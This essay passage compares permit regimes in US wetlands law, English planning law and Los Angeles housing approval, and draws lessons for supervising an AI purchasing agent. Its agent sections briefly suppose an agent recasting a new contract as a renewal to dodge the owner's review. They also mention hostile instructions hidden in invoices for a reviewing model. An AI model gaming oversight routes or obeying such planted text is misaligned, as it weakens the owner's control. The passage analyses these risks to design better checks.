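These delays make it easier to see how officials could abuse permits, as Epstein warned in 1995. An official who can refuse a project can ask for something in return for approval, even something unrelated to the harm the project would cause. A developer paying interest on a loan during a 253-day wait is in a weak position to argue. Epstein called the system a "racket", a word that Biber and Ruhl quote in their reply.

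Biber and Ruhl argue that general permits remove much of an official's opportunity to put pressure on applicants. The agency does most of its work before anyone applies: it assesses the harm, takes public comments and sets the same terms for everyone. An official who is writing a rule for all small sea walls has no particular owner to pressure. The default also changes, in their terms, from "prohibited until permitted" to "permitted until prohibited". General permits also help small firms, because paperwork costs a small firm nearly as much as it costs a large one.

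Some of the danger remains, because the district engineer can still demand an individual permit. The engineer may be able to win a concession just by threatening an applicant with an extra 200 days of delay.

Biber and Ruhl would choose between general and individual permits by considering how much harm an activity risks and how much that harm varies from case to case. Reviewing each case is expensive, so it is worthwhile only when it can prevent serious harm or secure a large benefit. General permits therefore suit activities where both the risk and the variation are low, and individual permits suit those where both are high. For the rest, they suggest an intermediate form, such as a general permit with advance notice. English planning law takes this approach to some kinds of development, permitting them as a class subject to a short check called prior approval.

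Other considerations can favor general permits, including the burden on small firms, how little the agency would learn from more paperwork, and the wish to avoid a political fight. Biber and Ruhl warn against relying on just one of these, especially the last.

### Sea walls and the charge of abuse

Benn and Fewell (2016), two former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency's water office, welcomed the argument in *Comment on The Permit Power Revisited*. They call the shift to general permits "the wave of the future", but would keep individual permits for pollution sources that could do more harm.

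Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), in *General Permits*, don't object to general permits in theory but accuse the Corps of abusing them in practice. They argue that the Corps has every incentive to stretch these permits, which save staff time and calm political opposition, while environmental groups can afford to challenge only a few in court. Congress also never defined "minimal". Sapp and Lipscomb were not neutral, since they worked for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which was then suing the Corps over the permit they use as their example. But their argument about incentives doesn't depend on who makes it.

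Nationwide permit 13, for example, covers sea walls and other defences against erosion. Under the 2026 version, an owner can still build up to 500 feet of wall without telling the Corps, provided that the work stays out of wetlands, uses only a limited volume of fill and triggers no other condition, such as the one on endangered species. Eleven neighbours could wall off a mile of shore under these conditions without sending any notice. A district engineer can also waive the 500-foot limit, but a bulkhead (an upright wall along the shore) cannot exceed 1,000 feet even with a waiver.

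Brandon's *A Wall Impervious to Facts* reports that walls already line 14% of American coasts and may line nearly a third by 2100. The walls speed up erosion at their base and leave far fewer species between the high and low tide lines. These totals don't separate walls built under permit 13 from other walls, but they suggest that the harm is hard to judge one wall at a time.

The law therefore requires the combined harm to be minimal as well. The Corps estimates that harm nationally before it issues a permit, then region by region, and again each time it confirms that a project qualifies. If local staff believe the total harm in a region is about to become more than minimal, they can ask for the permit to be suspended there. But the Corps sets no figure for when the total harm from sea walls becomes more than minimal, and it collects data only on the projects people report, so its staff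 have to estimate the rest. In its 2026 *Comment Letter* to the Corps, the environmental policy group EPIC asks for more openness about cumulative effects in each watershed.

Biber and Ruhl see the same pattern of small, widespread harms as a reason to use general permits. In The Regulatory Review, they give greenhouse gases as the classic case, since there are millions of sources and the realistic alternative to a general permit may be no regulation at all. This argument is persuasive for greenhouse gases but less so for sea walls. The Corps already handles more than 21,000 required notices a year, and it could require notice of every sea wall without requiring individual permits. Much of what Sapp and colleagues object to seems to come from letting people build without notifying the Corps, which a general permit doesn't have to allow.

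### Counting by project, by crossing and by farm

Whether a limit restrains the total depends on what counts toward it. For buildings, the Corps counts the whole project, and developers may not split a project to stay under the half-acre limit. They can count a later phase separately only if they would build it even without the other phases.

The rules are looser for pipelines and roads, because each crossing of a stream or wetland counts as a separate project. A pipeline with 40 crossings that each destroyed 0.09 acres would destroy 3.6 acres in all, about seven times the half-acre limit, but no single crossing would reach the tenth of an acre that requires notice. If the company must give notice for another reason, such as a crossing of navigable water, it has to list the other crossings, and the district engineer has to consider them together. Opponents challenged the 2017 and 2021 versions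 of the oil and gas pipeline permit in court. The case over the 2021 version was still pending in January 2026, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

The permit for cranberry growers has a cumulative cap. Each existing farm may disturb up to ten acres of wetland and other waters over the life of the permit, however many separate jobs that involves. The grower sends one notice and then needs no further approval until the total reaches ten acres. Because the cap applies to each farm separately, it doesn't limit the total area that twenty farms on the same river may disturb.

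### Forty payments of $450

Biber and Ruhl wrote about government agencies, but their two-part test also sorts the purchasing agent's work fairly well. The examples and suggested rules in this table are inferences from that test.

| | Cases much alike | Cases that vary |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | Pay a known supplier's $450 invoice: allow in advance | Answer a supplier's question: allow, and send the owner a copy |
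| **Serious harm** | Pay the $4,800 monthly rent: allow, with payee and sum fixed | Open a credit account: ask the owner each time |

Another reason to permit frequent, similar acts in advance is that asking a person about every tool call soon becomes a greater burden than the small mistakes it would catch. But the top left cell has the same weakness as the sea-wall permit. Suppose the agent reorders packaging whenever stock looks low, and the stock count is wrong. In one month it pays forty $450 invoices from a known supplier. Each payment is within the $500 limit, but together they come to $18,000, and the firm's use table would have prohibited a single payment of that size. A ban on splitting payments wouldn't help, because nobody has split one to get around the rule.

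With a cumulative cap of $5,000 per supplier per month, the software would allow the first eleven payments, which total $4,950, and stop the twelfth. Like the cranberry cap, this one applies to each supplier separately, so an agent that deals with ten suppliers could still spend $49,500. The firm also needs a cap on total spending. Both caps require a running total shared by all the firm's agents, which Progent's call-by-call rules can't provide. Because the total resets each month, an agent could also spend $4,950 with a supplier on the last day of one month and the same again the next morning.

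An expiry date works more slowly. If the $500 permission lapsed after 90 days, the agent could still make forty payments in a single month. But the owner would then have to decide whether to renew it, and would be likely to notice the packaging if the renewal request showed the quarter's total. Without that total, the owner could easily start renewing out of habit. The firm should also let the agent pay for orders it placed before the permission lapsed, or its suppliers will have the same complaint as the home builders.

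With a power like the district engineer's to call in a single case, the owner could stop a payment that the rules allow, perhaps because the supplier's bank details changed that morning. Biber and Ruhl explain that this power also separates a general permit from an exemption, since an agency can't pull an exempt project back for review. But the owner has to see the payment before the money leaves. The agent could hold the day's small payments, send the owner a list with totals at four o'clock, and pay at five unless the owner objects. Several packaging invoices on the same day would stand out more on this list than in separate messages.

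If silence counts as consent, an owner on a long flight would approve everything by default. A rule like the Corps's exception for endangered species could prevent this. The agent could send routine invoices at five unless the owner objected, but wait for explicit approval before sending a payment to a changed bank account.

In this example, the firm that grants the broad permission also loses the $18,000, so it has good reason to set a cap. It has much less reason if the same agent sends unwanted requests for quotes to hundreds of strangers, each of whom loses only a minute. The firm saves time and the harm falls on other people, which is closer to the situation Sapp and colleagues describe. Someone else, such as the company that runs the firm's email, would probably have to cap those messages.

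## Prior approval in England: development allowed in advance, subject to a short check

English planning law treats office-to-flat conversions much as the Corps treats wetland projects that need advance notice under a nationwide permit. Researchers have measured the resulting flats, and their findings give some evidence of what a short check can miss.

### Permission case by case since 1947

The Town and Country Planning Act 1947 took away English landowners' right to develop their land without permission. Development includes most building work and any significant change in how a building is used, so turning an office block into flats needs permission even if the outside stays the same. Later acts kept this default. The main national order on development, *The Town and Country Planning (General Permitted Development) (England) Order 2015*, still defines the "original" form of an older building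 as its form on 1 July 1948, when the 1947 system took effect.

The local council usually decides applications for planning permission. It has to follow its local plan, a published set of policies for the area, unless other relevant considerations, such as traffic or national policy, justify a different decision. An owner whose project fits the plan has a strong case but can't build by right, because the council may still refuse.

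A system that prohibits by default can still approve most of what people ask for. According to the housing ministry's *Planning applications in England* (2026), councils decided 298,100 applications in the year to March 2026 and granted 87% of them. They granted 76% of applications to create homes. These figures leave out people who withdrew or who never applied because they expected a refusal, and many successful applicants had probably changed their plans to suit the council.

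### Permission by class

Councils could not sensibly assess every porch and garden shed, so the national government itself grants permission for many kinds of work, known as permitted development. The 2015 order grants planning permission for many classes of work, each with its own limits and conditions, much as the Corps issues general permits. Owners can do some of this work without telling anyone, so there is no official count of it. A council that objects to a class in part of its area can withdraw the right there, and owners then need to make a full application. Most schemes that already have prior approval can still go ahead if the developer finishes within three years.

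Some classes of development require prior approval, and the council may then examine only the matters listed for that class. It can't refuse an office conversion just because it would prefer to keep the offices.

The check is more than a formality, as councils refused 21% of the 380,300 prior approval applications they reported between April 2014 and March 2026. They approved 24% and found that the other 55% needed no approval. In the first quarter of 2026, they accepted 69% of applications to change buildings into homes, compared with 76% of full housing applications. This doesn't show that the short check is stricter, because a council can refuse prior approval when a building falls outside the class of development allowed in advance, and the owner can then apply for full permission.

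### Converting an office, step by step

Since May 2013, owners have had the right to convert offices to homes without a full planning application. The main aim was to increase housing supply, according to RICS's *Assessing the impacts of extending permitted development rights to office to residential*, and the government also hoped to bring empty offices back into use. A broader right replaced the original in August 2021 and also covers premises such as shops, restaurants and gyms.

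Suppose a developer wants to turn a four-storey office block into 20 flats.

1. The developer checks that the building qualifies. It must have been in commercial use for at least two continuous years, and it can't be a listed building or stand in a national park, among other exclusions. Every flat must have at least 37 square metres of floor space and meet the national space standard, which asks for more in larger homes.
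2. The developer applies to the council, with a floor plan that shows the size and use of each room and the position of the windows.
3. The council puts up a notice at the site for at least 21 days or writes to the adjoining owners and occupiers. It also consults specialist bodies where necessary, such as the Environment Agency on flooding.
4. The council considers the listed matters. Five apply to every conversion: transport, contamination, flooding, noise from nearby businesses and natural light. Four more depend on the building, including fire safety in tall blocks and the loss of a nursery or health centre. The council must refuse if any room for living or sleeping lacks adequate natural light. Any conditions it attaches must relate to the listed matters.
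5. The developer may start once the council gives its approval or confirms in writing that none is needed. If the council has done neither and has not refused, the developer may start after 56 days. The two sides can agree in writing to a longer period.
6. If the council refuses, the developer can appeal to the national government, and an inspector normally decides. Neighbours can comment on the application but can't appeal against an approval.
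7. The developer must finish within three years.

The deemed approval in step 5 matters because councils often run late. The 56-day limit is the same as the standard eight-week period for a small planning application. In the first quarter of 2026, councils decided only 38% of minor applications within eight weeks, or 87% if extensions agreed with the applicant count as on time. An owner whose ordinary application is overdue can appeal but can't start work, whereas a developer seeking prior approval can begin once the deadline passes without a decision. It is unclear how often this happens, because *Planning applications in England* doesn't count approvals by silence separately.

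A missed council deadline doesn't override every rule. The 37-square-metre minimum limits the permission itself, so a flat of 30 square metres remains unauthorised however long the council takes. But natural light is something the council has to check, so on the wording of the rules, a bedroom without a window could apparently be allowed if the council missed its deadline.

### What the list left out

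In 2020 the ministry (MHCLG) published a study by Ben Clifford and colleagues at University College London (UCL) of the homes that these rights had produced. The study covered 11 areas of England. MHCLG's *Quality standard of homes delivered through change of use permitted development* describes the research as independent, although the ministry paid for it. The law firm Freeths reports in *Government study concludes that permitted development residential schemes create "worse quality" homes* (2020) that the researchers made 639 site visits and analysed the documents for 240 schemes in detail. Of those schemes, 138 had gone through prior approval, including 92 office conversions, and the other 102 had full planning permission.

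According to Inside Housing's *Permitted development creates worse quality homes says government commissioned report*, 22.1% of homes created through permitted development met the national space standard, compared with 73.4% of those with full permission. The 22.1% figure includes homes converted from shops and other buildings as well as offices.

The obvious explanation is that councils could not refuse a scheme because the flats were tiny, since floor space wasn't on the list. Developers didn't have to submit a floor plan with room sizes until August 2020, so some councils may not have known how small the flats would be. But the two groups of schemes may have differed in other ways. Developers who planned very small flats had good reason to choose the route with no check on size, and some of those flats would never have been built under full review. More than a quarter of the homes with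 full permission also fell short of the standard, which applies to ordinary applications only where the council has adopted it in its local plan.

Defenders of the policy can point to the number of homes created, which Freeths puts at more than 60,000 between 2013 and 2020, and a cramped flat may be better than no flat. But many of the schemes increased councils' costs while paying nothing towards local infrastructure and services, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Independent report finds homes created under PDR offer worse residential environments*.

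The government has lengthened the list several times, as the history of office conversions shows:

| From | Added to the rules |
|---|---|
| May 2013 | Checks on transport, contamination and flooding |
| April 2016 | Check on noise from nearby businesses |
| August 2020 | Check on natural light |
| April 2021 | Minimum floor space, as a limit on the permission itself |
| August 2021 | Checks for particular buildings, such as fire safety in tall blocks |

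The light requirement took effect eleven days after the study came out, so the government must have been preparing it already. According to Homebuilding & Renovating's *Permitted Development Rights*, new rights that began at the end of August 2020 required natural light but set no minimum floor space, and the government added one after criticism from councillors and people in the industry.

All of these rules still apply in 2026. In March 2024, the government removed the limit on the size of commercial building a developer can convert, and the requirement that the building stand empty first. MHCLG's *Housing supply* (2026) reports that 4,005 homes were created from former offices through permitted development in the year to March 2026, about 2% of England's net gain in housing.

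The current list still has gaps, such as heat. The building regulations on overheating don't cover these conversions either, and a large window that passes the check on light may make the room hotter. *Hot Housing*, from the planning charity TCPA, cites a UCL survey of 1,029 people living in converted buildings, in which 45.6% reported problems with overheating. The survey relies on what residents said, and *Hot Housing* gives no matching figure for other flats, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from the short check. TCPA also campaigns on the issue and has published a piece called *Why deregulated office to housing conversions must end*.

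The people who live with these gaps usually have no say in the council's decision. The council notifies the neighbours, but the future tenants don't yet know they will live there, and many will have little choice about it. Elton (2026), in *Homeless families stuck living in 'unsafe' former office blocks*, reports that thousands of homeless families live in converted offices despite concerns about fire and air pollution. The check now covers fire safety in tall blocks but not air pollution, although an earlier right to convert warehouses did include a check on air quality.

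### A short checklist for the purchasing agent

None of these sources discusses AI, so the following lessons for agents are inferences. Suppose the small firm allows its purchasing agent to order supplies for up to $5,000 from known suppliers, subject to a short check by the owner or an automatic reviewer. The check covers only whether the supplier is on the list, whether the price matches a written quote, and whether the firm has the money. The agent proposes to buy a year's supply of toner for $1,900. The order passes all three checks, even though the firm sold the printer last month.

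The owner could add a fourth question, about whether the firm still has the equipment, but the next mistake would probably be something else, such as a delivery to the firm's old address. England has been adding checks to its list in this way for more than a decade, and flats built before a check was added remain. A firm can change its list in a minute, so adding checks after mistakes is more reasonable for agents, at least where each mistake does little harm.

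Letting the reviewer refuse an order for any reason would turn every order back into a discretionary decision, and the check would no longer be short. A compromise would be to let the reviewer refuse only on the listed matters but refer an order to the owner for any reason. A reviewer that noticed the missing printer could then say so without having the power to block every purchase it found odd. This helps only if the reviewer can see more than the three answers about supplier, price and bank balance. Otherwise it is in the same position as a council that never received a floor plan.

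The firm should also review some finished purchases as a whole, including ones that passed every check. Researchers gathered the evidence on small flats by examining what developers had built, not by counting approvals. An owner who picked ten orders a month and asked whether each was worth making would find problems that no reviewer had been told to look for.

An agent may also learn which route involves the fewest questions. If contract renewals get the short check and new contracts go to the owner, an agent trying to finish its task has a reason to present a new service as an extension of an old contract. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, just as the developers who planned tiny flats were using a route that the law offered them.

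### When the owner's silence could count as approval

Deemed approval protects a developer who is paying interest on a loan while waiting for a council to decide. An agent has no loan and loses nothing by waiting. In a small firm, the owner who is slow to answer is also the person harmed by the delay, so there is no separate applicant to protect. The case for deemed approval is stronger in a large company, where a department may need parts urgently and the purchasing office has no particular reason to hurry.

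Whether silence should count as approval depends on how much loss a wrong decision would leave after the owner has tried to undo it. Let *p* be the chance that the owner would have refused, *L* the loss that would remain if the action went ahead anyway, and *D* the loss from delaying an action the owner would have approved. Going ahead on silence causes less loss on average than waiting when *p* × *L* is less than (1 − *p*) × *D*.

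Suppose the owner would refuse one request in twenty, and a day's delay costs the firm $20. The delay then costs an average of $19 per request. If the request is for the $3,200 deposit and the money can't be recovered, going ahead on silence costs an average of $160, so the agent should wait. If the request is for an order that the firm can cancel for $30, going ahead costs an average of $1.50, so the agent should do so. These figures are invented, and a real firm would have to guess at its own, but the results are far enough apart that a rough guess would do.

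For the purchasing agent, this suggests the following rules:

| Action | What remains after a mistake | If the owner doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a known supplier for a quote | A few minutes of the supplier's time | Send the request |
| Place a $600 order that the firm can cancel free for 48 hours | Nothing, if the owner notices in time | Place the order |
| Pay the $3,200 deposit | Probably the whole sum | Don't pay |
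| Open a credit account | Any debts run up before the owner closes it | Don't open it |
| Cancel a long-standing supplier's regular order | Perhaps a worse price, or no supplier | Don't cancel |

The agent can't take back a request for a quote, but so little is at stake that it can treat the owner's silence as approval. A cancelled regular order may be hard to restore, because the supplier may have given the firm's place to someone else. The $600 order is safe only if the owner will see it within the 48-hour cancellation period. An owner who is away for a week can't cancel in time, so the agent should treat the order as final.

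The firm should put its most important limits in the permission rule itself, as England did with floor space. For example, software could block every payment above $5,000. If the firm relies on the owner to check the limit, a larger payment can go through whenever the owner is too busy to answer the request.

When silence counts as approval, there must be rules for when the time limit starts and pauses. Under the 2015 order, an electronic message that arrives outside the recipient's business hours counts as received on the next working day. Without such a rule, an AI agent that sent a request at two in the morning with a four-hour limit could be approved by default at six. The order also lets a minister who is considering taking over an application pause the time limit. If the minister does take it over, silence no longer counts as approval.

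The owner of a purchasing agent would need to pause the deadline more often than a council does, because the agent could send 200 requests in a minute. An owner who had answered only ten by the deadline would have approved the other 190 without reading them. The firm could pause the deadline on every request whenever more than ten were waiting, but the agent would then have to wait for the owner just when it was making the most requests.

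## Los Angeles: approval by written standard compared with approval by judgement

English councils use some judgement even in a short check, such as when deciding whether a bedroom gets adequate natural light. Los Angeles separates rules from judgement more sharply. City staff must approve some blocks of flats if they meet written standards, but officials can refuse others of similar size that meet the same standards. Researchers have compared how long the two kinds of approval take.

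### Two routes for a block of flats

Suppose a developer wants to build 40 flats on a plot zoned for at least that many. If the design meets the written standards for things like height and parking, the developer can build by right. Staff check the plans against the zoning and building codes and must issue a permit if the plans comply, even if staff or neighbours dislike the building.

A project with 50 or more homes, or one that needs a variance, has to go through discretionary review as well as the technical check that a by-right building gets. In discretionary review, according to Soltas and Gruber's *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (2026), the planning department considers whether the project suits the land around it. Opponents can appeal the department's decision to one of seven area commissions, whose politically appointed members hold public hearings.

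Discretionary review usually triggers the California Environmental Quality Act, which requires public agencies to study a project's harm to the environment and reduce it. The consultancy ESA says a 1972 court decision extended the act to all projects that need discretionary permits. By-right projects are exempt, presumably because a study would be of little use to staff who cannot refuse the project. Soltas and Gruber report that about three in four developments of five or more homes face some form of environmental review, and that one in five of those reviews leads to an appeal.

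The by-right route used to be rare. Between 2014 and 2016, 6% of homes in projects of five or more homes were approved that way, according to California YIMBY's *By-Right Approvals* (2023). Developers of smaller blocks often asked for variances, which put those projects into discretionary review too.

### Comparing buildings of the same size

Small buildings are more likely than large ones to be approved by right, so a simple comparison of approval times would mostly measure the effect of size. The Transit Oriented Communities programme, which Los Angeles started in September 2017, made a better comparison possible. It lets developers build more homes with less parking near major transit stops if they reserve some of the homes for people on lower incomes. The city counts only the homes allowed without this bonus towards the 50-home threshold for discretionary review. A developer could therefore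 build 70 flats by right on a plot normally zoned for 45, while a 70-flat block elsewhere would need discretionary review.

*Does Discretion Delay Development?* (Manville, Monkkonen and colleagues, 2022) used this overlap to compare the time from application to permit for 352 projects of at least ten homes that received building permits between January 2018 and March 2020. After adjusting for features such as size, parking, plot shape, neighbourhood and council district, it found that by-right projects got their permits 28% faster.

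The unadjusted figures below come from the American Planning Association's *Discretionary vs. By-Right Approval* and California YIMBY's *Time is Money, and Money is Housing*. California YIMBY campaigns for more housing, and its research director, Nolan Gray, co-wrote the study.

| | Inside the transit programme | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Projects by right | 40 | 84 |
| Discretionary projects | 50 | 178 |
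| By-right projects faster by | 60 days | 248 days |
| Standard deviation, by right | 213 days | 211 days |
| Standard deviation, discretionary | 269 days | 407 days |

Discretionary projects outside the programme took a median of 748 days to approve. The standard deviation, which measures spread around the average, was 407 days, and going that far either side of the median gives a range from under one year to more than three. A developer who has to arrange a loan may find that range harder to deal with than the wait itself.

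### Easier projects and missing projects

The researchers acknowledge "some selection bias" in the study's abstract. Developers partly choose their own route, and one with a simple site can design a building that needs no exceptions. A developer with a steep plot or a complicated mix of uses may have to ask for several, and that building might take longer under any procedure. If so, some of the speed attributed to the by-right route comes from the projects themselves. Adjusting for the shape of the plot helps, but the researchers couldn't adjust for some other factors, such as the developer's experience.

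The smaller gap inside the programme may mean that selection explains much of the larger one. But the programme also simplified review for many projects that remained discretionary, as Manville, Gray and Phillips (2022) note in *By Transit, By-Right*, and that would narrow the gap too.

The dates of the sample may also favour the programme. A project that applied after the programme began had to get its permit within about 920 days to be in the study, while one that applied earlier could have taken longer. This matters less for comparisons between by-right and discretionary projects on the same side of the programme's boundary.

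The study also includes only projects that got a permit, which could bias its estimate in the opposite direction. Soltas and Gruber cite surveys in which California planners suggested that developers often abandon proposals during review. If discretionary review stops the slowest projects altogether, the 28% figure understates its effect.

Kestelman's *Effects of Transit-Oriented Incentive Programs* (2025) uses applications from 2004 to 2017 to estimate how the old discretionary process would have treated the projects that later used the programme. They had an estimated 89% chance of approval and a 20% chance of an appeal, almost the same as earlier projects. On this indirect evidence, the programme as a whole doesn't seem to have attracted unusually easy projects, but the estimates don't show which of them then went by right.

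Soltas and Gruber avoid part of the problem by comparing the same plot's price with and without approval. Some Los Angeles landowners obtain all the permits for a building and then sell the land with the permits attached. Among plots advertised more than once, approval raised the price of vacant land by 50%, or $48 per square foot, on average. This is strong evidence that developers will pay a lot to skip the process. But the premium reflects both the discretionary review and the technical check, so it doesn't show how much of the burden would disappear if every project were approved by right.

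### Faster approvals and the number of homes

Gabriel and Kung (2024), in *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*, estimated how faster approval would affect housing production. Among 2,677 Los Angeles projects, approval took about 37% of the nearly four years needed to finish one. Their model includes two effects on production. Developers who finish sooner can start their next building sooner, and shorter, more predictable waits make more projects worth starting. If approval times were 25% shorter and less variable, the first effect alone would raise the rate of production by 11.9%, and both together by 33.0%. Another version of the paper, summarised by California YIMBY, reports 13.5% and 24.6%, so the combined estimate seems sensitive to how the researchers model new projects.

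Kestelman compared land just inside the transit programme's boundary with land just outside and found no such increase. Developers proposed more homes inside, but the number that received permits barely changed. Her possible explanations include the pandemic, higher interest rates and a limit on how much developers could build at once. Applications also became less complete, and some didn't give the number of homes. An easier process may have encouraged developers to apply before they had a serious plan.

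California has since tried written standards on a larger scale. A 2017 state law, *SB 35*, gives qualifying blocks of flats by-right approval. A city must identify any conflict with its written standards by a deadline, or the project counts as complying. The City of Marina's *Comparison of State Laws for Streamlined Ministerial Process* lists demanding conditions, including that half the homes be affordable and that the builder pay prevailing wages, a legally set minimum for construction work.

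The Los Angeles Times' *A California housing law led to thousands of new homes, report says* (2023) reports 156 approved or pending projects under the law from 2018 to 2021, with 18,215 homes. Most of the projects were entirely affordable housing, and their developers told researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, that approval had become faster and more certain (Planetizen, 2023). These counts don't show how many of the homes would have gone ahead without the law.

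The law's extension, *SB 423*, closes two loopholes. Cities may not demand studies unrelated to the written standards. Developers must count everything they build on a site towards the project's size, along with buildings on neighbouring land split off from the site after January 1, 2023.

In December 2022 Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass ordered staff to approve fully affordable housing projects within 60 days. Approval had typically taken six to nine months. By November 2025 the city had approved 437 of the 490 projects on this fast track, in an average of 22 days, according to Connect CRE's *LA City Council Makes Mayor Bass’ ED1 Initiative Permanent*. The council made the order permanent the following month.

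Some of the growth came from developers switching to fully affordable blocks. The Real Deal's *LA’s affordable-housing fast-track packs development pipeline* (2025) reports that developers were increasingly choosing them because approval for market-rate blocks took about a year. The fast track clearly shortened the wait for approval, but only 23% of the approved homes have received building permits, according to Bisnow's *Fast Approvals, Slow Delivery*. It attributes this to financing and construction costs, and to a mismatch between where developers propose homes and where people want them.

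### An exemption from environmental review

In 2025 California exempted most new housing in built-up areas from environmental review. The law, AB 130, covers sites of up to 20 acres and doesn't require any affordable homes, according to Cox Castle's *Governor Signs Bill Enacting an Important New CEQA Exemption*. The law removes one part of discretionary review, but a council may still have to vote on a project.

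JBizNews' *Fault lines surface as projects tap California's CEQA exemption law* describes a dispute in Glendale, where a developer wanted to replace a closed department store with 682 homes. The project had an exemption and the support of city staff, but in October 2025 the council voted four to one to reject it, objecting to its scale and design. The state warned that the city was legally required to approve the project and could face fines of up to $34 million. The council reversed its decision in January.

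In Sacramento, two neighbourhood groups argued that a 332-flat project conflicted with the city's plan and zoning, which would have disqualified it from the exemption. The council rejected their appeals in April 2026. In *California's AB 130 shapes CEQA exemptions, faster pathways to infill housing* (2026), Nixon Peabody expects more disputes over whether projects qualify. Such disputes are narrower than disputes over whether a building is desirable, but written standards still leave room to argue about what their words cover.

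### The case for judgement

Officials who can weigh a whole project can respond to harm that nobody foresaw when writing the standards. California's older exemption for housing in built-up areas allowed this, because a project lost the exemption if there was a reasonable possibility that "unusual circumstances" would cause significant environmental harm. Nossaman's *CEQA Reform is Here* counts it as an advantage that the new law has no such exception. The change helps developers, since opponents could use such a broad phrase against almost any project. But it also means the city can no longer stop the rare project that meets every condition and is still harmful.

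Critics called another 2025 exemption, for advanced manufacturing, a pollution loophole, and in August 2026 the legislature passed a bill to narrow it, as Reyes-Velarde (2026) reports in *California lawmakers narrowed a controversial pollution loophole*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, according to Fulton's *Legislative Roundup* (2026). An overly broad category can therefore stay in force even after a majority of lawmakers has voted to narrow it.

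Discretion also gives neighbours a say on each proposed building. Under written standards, they have to object when the city drafts the rules, perhaps years before anyone proposes something next door. In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 45, which would have limited environmental reviews to 365 business days for housing and some other projects. With 76% of votes counted, 55.7% were against it, according to Reyes-Velarde's *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape* (2026). The result shows that review is popular, but not that it catches harm, and the people who speak at hearings may not represent the neighbourhood.

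Discretion also lets officials bargain for benefits such as a park or more affordable flats. Manville and colleagues think cities can get comparable benefits by publishing a list of what developers must provide, a "clear menu of exactions". By-right projects in the transit programme included many affordable homes, but a large share of these were in fully affordable projects, which would have contained them without any bargaining. Those homes are therefore little evidence of how much a city can get from ordinary developers. Noah Levine, who wrote the American Planning Association's summary, asks whether the delay might be worthwhile when a city wants public space or infrastructure rather than affordable homes.

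Still, the evidence puts the burden of proof on those who defend discretionary review. Kestelman estimates that officials approved most projects anyway, so the benefits of review must come mainly from improving projects or discouraging bad ones. Those benefits have to justify long and unpredictable waits for all the other projects. The case for keeping judgement is strongest where harm would be serious and hard to describe in advance.

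### Two rules for paying an invoice

The small firm with the purchasing agent also has to choose between a written standard and judgement, though applying the Los Angeles evidence to it is an inference. The firm could tell the agent to pay an invoice if it matches a signed order and the payee is on file, or it could have an automatic reviewer approve any payment that seems sensible. Four hypothetical invoices show how each rule can fail.

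| Invoice | Matches order, payee on file | "Seems sensible" |
|---|---|---|
| $1,240 for shelves that never arrived | Pay | Perhaps hold, if the reviewer checks deliveries |
| $460 for a directory listing nobody ordered | Don't pay | Quite possibly pay |
| $865 for an $840 order plus delivery | Don't pay | Pay |
| $390 for 400 rubber ducks, ordered for a trade fair | Pay | Perhaps refuse |

The written rule gives the wrong result for the first and third. A match proves only that two documents agree, and it proves even less if the agent can sign orders itself. The firm could add proof of delivery to the rule and allow small delivery charges, but it would have to anticipate the need for both.

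A reviewer relying on judgement gets the second and fourth invoices wrong for a different reason. A fake invoice for a directory listing looks normal because such listings are an ordinary expense, while the genuine order for ducks looks like a mistake. The sender also writes much of what the reviewer reads, and can add a convincing reminder that payment is overdue or hide instructions to the model. The written rule requires a signed order, which the sender cannot create by changing the wording of the invoice.

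If an AI model reviews an agent's requests, the delay measured in Los Angeles matters less because the model can answer in seconds. But its decisions may still be unpredictable. If it approves payment for the ducks on Tuesday and refuses a similar order on Thursday, neither the supplier nor the owner can plan ahead.

SB 131, a companion to AB 130, suggests a way to combine the two rules. CEB's *From Environmental Review to Threshold Fights* (2026) explains that when a housing project misses an environmental exemption by a single condition, the review covers only that condition. The firm could likewise pay matching invoices automatically and, when an invoice fails one condition, ask the owner only about that condition. For the $865 invoice, the question would be whether the $25 delivery charge is right. If the payee is not on file, the owner should confirm the payee's identity by calling a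 phone number the firm already has. An invoice that fails both conditions would need a full review.

The firm can also test its rules more cleanly than researchers could in Los Angeles, where the same building can't go through both approval processes. It could run both rules on last year's invoices without paying anything, then have the owner mark which decisions were wrong. Because both rules would be applied to the same invoices, differences in their results couldn't come from one rule getting easier cases. But the test wouldn't show how suppliers might change their behaviour once they knew the rule. Developers in Los Angeles switched to fully affordable blocks to get faster approval, and a supplier who learned that an invoice only had to match the order could bill for the full amount after delivering half the shelves.

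## Building permits, inspections and a permit check for coding agents

Building departments check twice because a building can have problems even when its plans are in order. Staff review the drawings before work starts, and inspectors later visit the site to check the work. In 2026 a software developer described adapting the permit, but not the site visit, for AI coding agents.

### From plans to a certificate of occupancy

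The International Building Code is a model code that American states and cities adopt as law, often with local changes. Its publisher, the International Code Council, describes a sequence of plan review, permit, inspections and certificate. For a new block of flats it works like this:

1. The owner submits drawings and specifications detailed enough to show that the building will comply.
2. The building department reviews them. The code sets no fixed deadline, only "a reasonable time".
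3. If the plans comply, the department issues a permit for the work they show. A builder who wants to depart from the plans has to submit amended ones for approval. The permit lapses if work doesn't start within 180 days.
4. The builder stops at set points for inspections. An inspector looks at the steel in the foundations before the builder pours the concrete, and at the frame, pipes and wiring before walls hide them. The International Code Council's *2024 International Building Code Errata Complete* (2024) gives the wording for another inspection, which covers insulation, windows, ducts and the efficiency of heating equipment.
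5. If work breaks the code or is dangerous, the building official can issue a stop-work order. In the companion code for houses, according to Jaspector's *Stop Work Orders Under IRC 2024*, the order can halt the whole site or only the work it names.
6. After the final inspection, the department issues a certificate of occupancy, and people may move in.

Small jobs often need no permit but still have to meet the building code, as Open Exam Prep's *Core Workflows and Decision Points* warns people studying the residential code. Similarly, a rule that lets an agent edit files without asking doesn't make every edit acceptable.

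Plan review catches design faults while they can still be fixed by changing the drawing. A reviewer can see that a staircase is too narrow for the number of people who would use it in a fire, but cannot tell from the drawings that a plumber later cut a hole through a fire wall and left it open. An inspector can find the hole, but only before the plasterboard goes up, and may not notice that the engineer underestimated the load on a neatly built beam.

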